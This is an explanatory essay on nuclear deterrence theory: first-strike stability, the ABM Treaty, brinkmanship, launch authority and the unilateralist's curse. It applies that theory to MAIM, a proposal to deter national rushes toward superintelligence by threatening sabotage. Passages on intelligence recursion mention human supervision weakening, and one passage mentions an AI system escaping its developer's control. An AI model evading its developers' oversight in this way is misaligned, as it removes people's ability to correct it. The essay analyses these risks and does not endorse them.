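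A retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime. In war, its weapons must survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered or evacuated. If a weapon has a 70% chance of completing each of these five steps, only about 17% of the force succeeds. Having as many weapons as the enemy is therefore a poor measure of whether a country can retaliate.

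The United States eventually built a force that could survive a first strike and retaliate. In 1967 it had 1,000 missiles in underground silos, 656 on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. In *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), he said more than 2,200 weapons were on alert and estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The alert force could lose four-fifths of its weapons and still do that much damage if the rest reached their targets. Wohlstetter had been right that building such a force would take years of effort, but the balance was less delicate than his title, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, suggested.

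### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Missile defences threatened this balance because they work best against a weakened enemy. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of them. An attacker with 200 perfect interceptors could stop all 200 surviving missiles. If the other state struck first with all 1,000, the same interceptors would stop only a fifth of them. Defences therefore reduce the damage a state suffers after striking first much more than the damage it suffers when struck first. If they cut $F$ from 95 to 60 and $S$ from 100 to 95, the threshold for attack falls from 0.95 to 0.63.

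Kent and Thaler (1990) similarly concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that a nationwide defence on either side would generally make a first strike more tempting. They thought a small system might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without increasing that temptation, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large.

Defences also give the rival a reason to build more missiles. A study that Glenn Kent describes in *Thinking About America's Defense* found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American effort to limit damage, and spend less than the United States had. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara likewise expected the Soviet Union to answer an American system with a larger offensive force, which would leave the United States no safer. At a summit in June 1967 he explained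 this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

That September McNamara warned in a speech of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", but also announced that the United States would build a thin missile defence after all (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*). A RAND expert quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* defended it as a card to play in negotiations.

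The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, usually called the ABM Treaty, in May 1972. It prohibited each country from defending its whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The area had a radius of 150 kilometres, so nearly all of each country remained open to retaliation.

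The treaty also made a sudden expansion harder. Each side had to place new early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outward, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors over its interior. Neither side could develop, test or deploy rapid-reload launchers or defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Unlike most limits on weapons, this rule stopped some technologies before deployment, but it did not ban laboratory research. Each side could also modernise its permitted defences and test them at agreed test sites.

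The treaty kept defences small, which removed one reason to build more offensive missiles, and its preamble gives this as a purpose. But it did not limit offensive weapons, which the two countries handled in a separate interim agreement and further talks. Each country could still seek an advantage by making its missiles better at destroying the other's, for example by putting several warheads on one missile so that it might destroy several missiles in their silos. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1991) wrote in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that multiple warheads and vulnerable command centres would almost certainly let the side that struck first destroy more than it lost. He thought this could tempt leaders to strike first if they cared mainly about how many weapons each side had left, but not if they expected any nuclear war to ruin both countries.

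The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. How much it slowed the race is hard to say, because nobody knows how many missiles each country would have built against a large defence. The case that the treaty made a first strike less tempting is stronger, since it rests on the fact that interceptors work better against fewer missiles.

### Brinkmanship and smaller wars

Secure retaliation left the United States with another problem. It had promised to defend West Berlin, which was surrounded by Soviet-controlled territory, but could not do so with conventional forces. A threat to start an all-out nuclear war over Berlin was hard to believe because carrying it out would have been suicidal.

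Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk of war instead of certain war. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion will not believe him, but the companion may row if the man starts rocking the boat. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper, where a person can slip despite trying not to.

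Brinkmanship makes waiting dangerous for both sides. At a 1% risk of war per week, the total risk is about 10% after ten weeks and 23% after half a year. The tactic is tolerable only if the other side gives in quickly. If each side expects the other to give in first, the total risk keeps growing.

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling sent President John F. Kennedy a memo about how to use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he recommended choosing targets for the message that striking them would send, and his advice implied being ready to explode a weapon on Soviet territory as a demonstration. But Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviet Union might use six, and eventually one side would stop signalling and launch a full first strike to gain the advantage. The essay also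 points out that in one book Schelling was urging governments to make nuclear war less likely, while in another he was explaining how to exploit the risk of it.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 showed that the risk was real. Jervis recounts that a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and that this convinced Kennedy the crisis had become too dangerous to continue. The loss of control put pressure on Kennedy to settle, as Schelling's theory predicts, but it could also have started a war.

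Making nuclear war less likely may also encourage smaller wars. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) explains that states with secure nuclear forces feel safer starting a conventional conflict, an effect known as the "stability-instability paradox". Schelling and Halperin accepted that arms control might have this effect, but thought it could be reasonable to take that risk to make all-out war less likely.

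Jervis thought the paradox was overstated. Nobody can be sure that a small war will stay small, so even a state with secure forces has reason to avoid conventional fighting with a nuclear rival. He noted in 1991 that more than 25 years had passed since the last major superpower crisis. This is some evidence against the paradox, though it covers only two countries, and the United States fought a long war in Vietnam in those years. Jervis accepted that the paradox would apply if arms control worked too well, because leaders who thought crises were safe would start more of them or take bolder risks to put pressure on each other.

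*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a model that supports part of this worry. When war does little harm and striking first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive if it expects aggression from the other, as in Schelling's story of the burglar. Otherwise, each side tends to back down if it expects the other to be tough, which gives both a reason to look tough. Making war more harmful can therefore lead the sides to act tough to make each other back down, instead of being aggressive out of fear. In the model, this does not always make conflict less likely.

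### Launch on warning

A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them while the enemy's are still in the air, a policy called launch on warning. This can deter an attack as secure forces do, because the attacker still expects retaliation, but leaders must decide within minutes whether to launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it and relaying the warning take up much of that time.

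In the radar example, a leader with forces that would survive a first strike could wait for the second sensor, but one who relies on launch on warning may have to act on the first report, which had about a 30% chance of being false. Rules about who may order a launch help only if there is time to follow them. The official threshold may be 0.95, but a leader who believes that waiting means losing the power to retaliate will act on a weaker warning.

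Schelling thought that people worried too much about accidents and too little about how leaders responded to them. In an article on accidental war quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wrote that "the remedy is not just preventing accidents but constraining decisions." A false alarm cannot start a war unless somebody acts on it. A country with enough submarines at sea has little need to launch its land-based missiles on warning, because it can use the submarines to retaliate hours or days after an attack.

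### Why the research continues

Deterrence removes the reward for striking first, but it leaves most of the reward for inventing a better weapon. Some research is needed to keep deterrence working, since a retaliatory force that is safe today may become vulnerable when the enemy's missiles become more accurate. McNamara said that the United States would strengthen its forces as necessary whatever the Soviet Union intended, and that it had to plan for the worst plausible case. If both sides plan this way, each gives the other a reason to keep strengthening its forces.

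A new technology may also promise an escape from mutual vulnerability. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative funded research into a defence against Soviet missiles while the ABM Treaty was in force, according to the encyclopedia article *ABM treaty*. One fear was that the United States could destroy much of the Soviet missile force in a surprise attack and then shoot down the few missiles fired in retaliation. The research did not produce such a defence, but a rival has to decide how to respond before it knows whether a project will succeed.

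This fear of the future may be more dangerous than fear of an imminent attack. Jervis found it hard to name one war that both sides would have wanted to call off as soon as it started. States have more often gone to war over political aims, or because they expected their position to get worse. He noted that the usual test of crisis stability compares striking first with striking second and leaves out how a state expects to do if peace lasts.

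The inequality can include this. If peace is expected to cost the state $D$, for example because its rival is about to gain a decisive technology, waiting costs $qS + (1-q)D$, and the state does better to strike when

$$q > \frac{F - D}{S - D}$$

With secure forces, $F = 95$ and $S = 100$, so the threshold is 0.95 when $D$ is 0. It falls to 0.75 when $D$ is 80 and to 0.50 when $D$ is 90. If $D$ is above 95, the state does better to strike even when it is sure that no attack is coming. A loss that large is an extreme assumption, but a state might make it if it expected to lose its ability to retaliate and, as a result, its independence. The same fear underlies mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which would give a frightened state an option short of nuclear war.

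## Deterring a rush for superintelligence by the threat of sabotage

A state with secure nuclear weapons may still attack if it expects a rival's new technology to ruin it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang tried to turn this fear into a reason for restraint. They argued that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it might destroy them all. They therefore expected rivals to sabotage the project before it was complete, so a government that foresaw this would gain little by rushing. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

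### What the threat covers

The threat applies to bids for dominance rather than to AI in general. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become very large, because only the leader's research would accelerate. Human supervision would also be weakest when mistakes were most dangerous.

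Rivals would escalate in steps, from espionage and covert disruption to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the highest steps extend beyond AI to wider hostilities. Escalating slowly gives the target several chances to stop and shows that the attacker is serious.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists, whether or not any government adopts it as policy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains why. Frontier AI needs hardware costing billions of dollars, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying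 on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology.

This shows that states could sabotage each other's projects, but not that they would, or that the prospect would deter anyone. So far, such deterrence is mostly a forecast. In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen such threats or sabotage, apart from export controls. In a later RAND Corporation essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr reports that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden and decisive defeat.

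### What would keep the threat from starting a war

A state can threaten sabotage without anybody's agreement, but the proposal needs institutions to keep the threat from causing a war. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered dangerous and refine their criteria in continuing talks. They would agree on the order of escalation, so that no government mistook a minor disruption for the start of a war. Developers would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections would help governments tell whether a project was a bid for dominance or a consumer service.

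MAIM requires states to leave their AI projects open to attack, because a rival might take heavy fortification as preparation for a rush. The ABM Treaty similarly kept most of each country exposed to retaliation. But a data centre that a foreign state can disrupt may also be easier to steal from, which would conflict with Hendrycks and his co-authors' aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* accepts that a government that wanted MAIM to work might have to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity.

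Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring, such as surprise breakthroughs and attacks based on poor intelligence. They are partly right, since a frightened state could bomb a data centre even without a doctrine of sabotage. But a government that adopts such a doctrine will also prepare to carry it out, and its rival will notice the preparations.

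### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare the scheme with mutual assured destruction on seven points. The differences that bear most on haste are these:

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching weapons, which sensors can detect | Rushing to superintelligence, which happens gradually and indoors |
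| Time to respond | Hours or days, if the retaliatory force is secure | Months or years if progress is steady, perhaps days if it is not |
| Damage | Almost certain destruction | A delay of unknown length |
| When the threatening state acts | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |

The timing of the response matters most. A state with a secure second strike can wait until it is attacked, but one that relies on MAIM must act before its rival finishes building superintelligence. If it waits too long, the rival may be strong enough to block any attack on it. Mazarr therefore thinks MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence.

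Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that MAIM relies on preemption, so it does not need a secure second strike and can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Early publicity for MAIM was less clear about its reliance on preemption. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* said that a rival's destabilising project should "provoke retaliation".

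The comparison with Iran helps less than it seems to, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay who defends the proposal concedes that poor visibility and unreliable attacks make MAIM less stable than mutual assured destruction.

### Seeing a rush in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm is harder to see and may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less hardware than they expected. Progress is also hard to track because it may come in spurts and many laboratories at many sites contribute to it. Close spying is also dangerous, since a state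 can use what it learns to speed up its own project.

Arnold fears that a state may miss a real breakthrough, or that it may see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. If each side also expects the other to make the second error, each has a reason to attack first.

The formula for a first strike shows how the loss from carrying out an attack affects these mistakes. Suppose a government puts the chance of a secret dash at 10%, then receives a report of stockpiling. It would get such a report in 80% of real dashes and 20% of ordinary build-ups, so the chance of a dash rises to about 31%. If a physical attack always works and prevents a loss of 100, but brings a loss of 25 itself, the government does better to attack whenever the chance of a dash is above 25%. It therefore attacks, although an ordinary build-up is still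 more likely. If it had time to consult another, equally reliable source that found no stockpiling, it would put the chance back at 10% and hold off.

Covert disruption might cause a loss of only 5, which lowers the threshold to 5%. The government would then sabotage its rival before receiving any report. An escalation ladder therefore makes mistakes less harmful but more common, and the scheme is safer only if small attacks do not escalate.

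Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to check. They also expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI finds this expectation circular, because a state that cannot detect a violation cannot credibly threaten to punish it, and so cannot use the threat to obtain the inspections it needs to detect violations. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can see, such as a large data centre of unknown purpose, but the projects it threatened might be harmless.

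### Thresholds that a rival can approach slowly

Even a state that can see everything a rival is doing has to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which the leader advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack. A nuclear launch doesn't pose this problem. The problem is already practical, since Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see early signs of an intelligence explosion in the current use of AI coding agents to build AI. A ban on fully autonomous research would still allow a great deal of nearly autonomous research.

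Hendrycks and Khoja think that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. If verbal warnings fail, a minor act of sabotage can show the rival that it has crossed the threshold.

A government knows whether it is attacking a power grid, but AI companies may cross a vague threshold in the normal course of business, before their own government notices. MIRI would place the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond between discovering a violation and the moment it becomes decisive. However, states would also give up some harmless uses of advanced AI, or at least wait longer for them.

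### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy and move work to another site. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the critique mentions, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing. These games are few, but they suggest that countries could come to accept sabotage as a routine part of racing.

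The stakes make this worse. Suppose a completed rush is worth $G$, a sabotaged one $X$, and holding back $B$. If sabotage works with probability $\sigma$, it deters the rush only when

$$\sigma > \frac{G - B}{G - X}$$

With $G = 100$, $B = 40$ and $X = 10$, sabotage must work at least two-thirds of the time. If the prize is worth 1,000, sabotage must work 97% of the time.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a related objection: a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. In the formula, $X$ then equals $B$, and sabotage deters only if it is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that if rivals threaten only the most dangerous methods, a state can keep most of the benefits of AI by choosing safer ones, which in effect raises $B$. They add that a state determined to rush would have to spend heavily on protecting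 its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

This is a good answer if slower development is a real alternative. If it isn't, the attacker has to lower $X$ by threatening damage beyond the AI project. MIRI warns that this means threatening punishment instead of trying to make the rush fail, and that punishment is more likely to escalate.

Covert attacks may even make a later war more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

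### Why the standoff may never form

A nuclear power can answer a threat to sabotage its AI with threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Faced with such a threat, China might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could also threaten massive retaliation, disperse its computers and conceal its progress. Governments are used to treating AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, so Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have to reverse an established norm.

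Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norm to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is possible, but nuclear norms formed after two cities had been destroyed. Governments might have to accept the new norm based on an argument about a technology that does not yet exist.

Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. This is the product of three probabilities: that China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it (about 70%), that its attacks then delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and that the United States then backs down (60%). Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show how a scheme can be plausible at every step and still probably fail. Delaney also suggests that Russia may have more reason to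 attack than China, because it cannot otherwise compete.

### Racing because losing looks worse

A deeper objection is that a shared danger cannot deter a state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that both states would suffer a catastrophe whichever of them deploys first, so the prospect of one does not affect their decision. An essay for the Lowy Institute likewise concludes that states will race even when the chance of catastrophe is high, because defeat looks worse, and it calls the hope that deterrence will save us a delusion.

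In a simplified version of Tan's argument, let $p$ be the chance that deployment causes a catastrophe, $K$ the harm to each state if it does, and $V$ the winner's prize if all goes well. Deploying first is worth $(1-p)V - pK$, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth $-pK$. Deploying is therefore better by $(1-p)V$, which does not depend on $K$. With $p = 0.5$, $V = 1$ and $K = 10$, deploying gives −4.5 and waiting gives −5. Raising $K$ to 100 makes both far worse, but the gap is still 0.5.

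Sabotage changes this result, because the rival's deployment is no longer certain. If a state that waits can stop its rival with probability $\sigma$, waiting is worth $-(1-\sigma)pK$, and it does better to rush only when

$$(1-p)V > \sigma p K$$

The cost of catastrophe now affects the choice again. In the first example, leaving aside the cost of the attack, waiting is the better choice even if sabotage works only a little more than 10% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja could use this as a reply to Tan, but the state avoids a reckless deployment only because it is ready to attack, and the argument gives no reason for restraint to a government that thinks $p$ is tiny.

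Tan's result also depends on taking the rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts this assumption with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which both states can choose restraint before the race begins. In that model, restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. A threat of sabotage could help states keep an agreement to hold back, and sharing the winner's prize, one of Tan's remedies, would reduce the temptation to break it.

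### Resilience as an alternative

In place of MAIM's threat of sabotage, Mazarr's later essay proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. Both would also improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make their societies and data centres hard to disrupt. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, without a single moment at which one side wins. A mutual threat to strike over ambiguous progress could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as Mazarr and his colleagues had warned.

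*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly recommends a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy would reduce what a state loses by coming second, which in the race models lowers the incentive to cut corners. It is not meant to slow AI down, and it offers little protection against a system that escapes its developer's control.

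Resilience also conflicts with MAIM. Dispersal and fortification would reassure Mazarr, but Hendrycks and Khoja regard them as possible signs of a bid for dominance. Because fortification takes time, a laggard that believes in MAIM might attack before the leader finishes it. Mazarr's pledges are meant to calm the laggard's fear, though he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

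### Whether the haste moves to the attacker

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could slow a rush if rivals can see each other's projects, sabotage is reliable, slower development remains acceptable, and AI systems would need months to improve themselves recursively. The leader would then lose by hurrying, and the laggard would have time to check its evidence. If any of these conditions fails, the laggard may have to decide quickly on ambiguous evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a state that mistakenly concludes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, fires missiles to uphold deterrence, and risks nuclear war. It also predicts that large data centres will eventually become unnecessary, which would make such mistakes more likely.

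At present, the threat of sabotage seems more likely to make governments rush into an attack than to stop them from rushing. The inspections that would make the threat safe do not exist, and the scheme relies on the threat to bring them about. The threat has a better chance of restraining haste as a way to enforce an agreement that already includes inspections and early limits, which Hendrycks and Khoja also want it to become. Even then, someone would have to judge whether the other side had broken the agreement, and covert disruption is the step a government could take with the least evidence and the fewest people involved.

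## Who must agree before a state acts

Several states may be able to sabotage the same AI project, and under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each decides for itself whether the project has gone too far. If they disagree, the most alarmed state decides for all of them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, showed that this problem arises even among actors who all want the same outcome. Each actor estimates the net benefit of an act, with some random error. If any of them can act alone, the most favourable estimate determines whether the act happens, and the most favourable of several estimates is usually too high.

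One example involves twenty countries that could each cool the planet with sulphate particles. If nineteen decide against it but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, the temperature falls for all of them. This could happen without any rivalry between the countries, though rivalry would make it worse.

### Five judges and one decision

A concurrence rule requires the consent of more than one person or body before an action can go ahead. To see how much such a rule helps, suppose that five independent judges each mistake a harmful act for a good one with probability $p = 0.1$. If one approval is enough, the harmful act goes ahead with probability

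$$1 - (1-p)^5 = 1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$$

With twenty judges, the figure is 88%. Suppose also that each judge approves a good act with probability 0.9. Different rules then give these results:

| Who must approve | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 99.999% |
| One judge, named in advance | 10% | 90% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 92% |
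| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimity stops almost every harmful act, but it also stops 41% of the good ones, because the most pessimistic judge decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. They illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, who could have left the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but had to stay because one giantess refused.

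The best rule depends on how the expected harm from bad proposals, $h$ (how often they come up times the damage each would do), compares with the expected benefit from good ones, $b$. Unanimity beats letting anyone act alone whenever $h > b$, but it beats a simple majority only when $h$ is more than about 47 times $b$. A mistaken nuclear strike might meet that test, but most scientific research doesn't. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs, and that people already understand the dangers in the exceptions, such as weapons technology.

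That last claim is doubtful for a technology nobody has used yet. Armstrong (2016) argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and activities with little regulation. One of his examples is research on flu viruses, where the chance of a catastrophic escape is small and researchers tended to rely on internal reviews.

### Whether people correct for the curse themselves

A judge who is about to act alone could ask why nobody else has acted. If good and harmful acts are equally common, an act that one judge favours and the other four have each judged harmful has a 1 in 730 chance of being good.

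But the judges usually can't see one another's opinions. If all of them held back for this reason, nobody's inaction would be evidence of anything. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad and all five follow the same policy, they do best if each judge who favours the act goes ahead about half the time. The harmful act then happens 23% of the time, which is better than 41% but worse than letting one named judge decide. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point with a rule that the tallest person decides. The rule is silly and offers no protection against that person's own mistakes, but it removes the group's bias towards acting.

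People often fail to make even the simpler correction. The game theory paper *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes the closely related "winner's curse", in which the winner of an auction overpays because the highest bid tends to come from whoever most overestimated the value. In one laboratory study, construction managers with years of bidding experience did no better than students. Practice usually reduces the mistake, but governments get very little practice at deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

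Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In one game, described in Baldava's *Unilateralist*, each player gets a private hint of known reliability about which of two boxes contains a reward. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B, and then everyone must open B.

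Participants usually acted too often. They acted when their own information made the act look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back from acts that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

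### When two opinions are really one

Unanimity does so well in the table because five independent mistakes rarely coincide. But officials deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons would mostly rely on the same radar report. Suppose a faulty report misleads all five judges in 5% of cases, and each judge is still wrong 10% of the time overall, with the remaining errors independent. Under a unanimity rule, the judges would then approve a harmful act about 5% of the time, roughly 5,000 times as often as if all their errors were independent. Adding more judges who read the same report wouldn't help, but a second, independent sensor might.

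People also influence each other. Researchers at Boston College and the University of Pittsburgh gave participants a chance to cheat by claiming extra raffle tickets. Of those deciding alone, 54% cheated, compared with 73% of those deciding with a partner. If two partners had judged independently and either could refuse, only about 29% of pairs would have cheated. A raffle is very different from a war, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second person who must approve a decision will judge it independently.

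Sharing a decision may also weaken the fear of sole blame that made some of Lewis and colleagues' participants more careful. This alone is unlikely to make two judges worse than one. If a single judge wrongly approves 10% of harmful acts, two independent judges who must both agree will approve fewer, unless sharing the decision raises each one's error rate above about 32%. A source of error that affects both judges is the more serious problem.

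### How one person came to control American nuclear weapons

On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his explicit authority. Wellerstein's 2019 paper on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), *NC3 Decision Making*, traces the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to this order, which became a written policy in 1948. Truman's administration feared that the armed forces would be too ready to use the bomb in a war, so it gave the decision to one civilian as a restraint. This worked at least through the 1960s, when presidents several times resisted more warlike military advice.

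Speed then became a second reason for the policy. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, explain in *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2019 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that American planners feared a surprise Soviet attack and designed procedures that let the president respond within minutes. No statute limits the president's power to use the weapons. Presidents may consult their advisers but don't have to. A determined president could also bypass the defence secretary, who many people assume can veto a launch.

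Nobody below the president is supposed to be able to use a nuclear weapon alone. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together at each sensitive step. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without a code. Both measures can stop a thief or a rogue officer, but neither restrains the president, because a valid presidential order directs the two authorised people to act and releases the codes.

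Officials have sometimes improvised a check on a leader's power to order a nuclear launch. During the Watergate scandal, when President Richard Nixon was drinking heavily, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a launch order. The political scientist Brendan Green recounts this in War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* and expects the armed forces to resist an unexpected launch order in peacetime.

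Wellerstein asks why, if people are relying on an informal military veto, nobody has written it down. Such a veto would undo the civilian control that the president's sole authority was supposed to protect. It would also be least reliable when a bad order seemed plausible, for example in a crisis, when the president's advisers might also favour attacking.

### What other nuclear states reportedly do

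Governments keep these procedures secret, so comparisons rely on incomplete reports. Wellerstein's survey gives the following picture:

| Country | Who has to agree to a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| United States | The president |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister |
| Russia | Two of three: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff |
| France | The president and a senior officer on the president's staff, each with half of the codes |
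| China | The heads of two committees, who in 2019 were the same person |
| Israel | The prime minister and the defence minister, or another minister if one person holds both posts |

China's arrangement is worthless as a check while one person heads both committees. Israel's has a rule for exactly that situation.

With the error rates used above, two of three independent judges would approve a harmful act 2.8% of the time and a good one 97% of the time, so in theory Russia's rule is better than a single judge on both counts. But nobody outside Russia knows whether the president has to be one of the two, and a minister who owes the job to the president may not be very independent.

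### Proposals for a second American vote

Several proposals would keep the decision within a small group. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would require the attorney general to certify that a launch order is legal and within the president's authority. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter would also require consent from the next two people in line for the presidency, usually the vice president and the Speaker of the House. If nobody could reach them in time, the president could act alone, so an enemy would gain nothing by killing them first.

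Wellerstein doubts that a legal test would prevent many rash strikes. The United States already considers its nuclear war plans lawful, including some very large ones, so the attorney general might approve an order that was legal but unwise. Under Gronlund and colleagues' rule, two people judge whether the strike should happen at all, which is closer to the judgement that matters. But groupthink is a greater danger when only two people need to be persuaded.

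Other proposals involve Congress. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright proposed requiring its approval for the first use of nuclear weapons, and in 1975 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists proposed giving the decision to a committee of congressional leaders. A bill introduced in 2017 would have banned a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised it. Mulligan (2017), in *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons*, notes that Congress has not declared war since the Second World War. It is unclear whether such a law would be constitutional, partly because courts often refuse to rule on wartime disputes between Congress and the president.

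The 2017 bill would stop a president from ordering a deliberate surprise attack alone, but not from launching in response to a false alarm, which is the mistake a leader with only minutes to decide is most likely to make. The bill counts an attack as a first strike only if the president has not concluded that the enemy fired nuclear weapons first, at the United States or an ally. A president who believed a false alarm would have reached that conclusion, and so could launch without asking anybody.

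Moniz and Nunn also want Congress to consent to first use, with an exception for an attack that has begun or is imminent. This leaves the same gap, but they warn that requiring consent for every use could weaken deterrence. They would narrow the gap in other ways, such as having the president consult senior officials whenever time allows and changing American and Russian forces to give leaders more time. Bruce Blair's more radical proposal is to give up land-based missiles and launch on warning and rely on forces that could survive an attack, which would give a second official time to object.

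### The case against more vetoes

States want their nuclear weapons to work whenever ordered and never otherwise. Green argues that requiring several people's approval sacrifices too much of the first aim for the second. Waiting for Congress or a court could cause the United States to miss its chance to destroy North Korean missiles that were about to fire. Retaliating after an attack would become harder, because more people would have to survive and stay in contact. A rival might also take more risks in a crisis if it thought Washington would struggle to agree on a response. Rachel Whitlark, a contributor to *Policy Roundtable* by Jackson, Tannenwald and colleagues, adds that allies who doubted American protection might build their own nuclear weapons.

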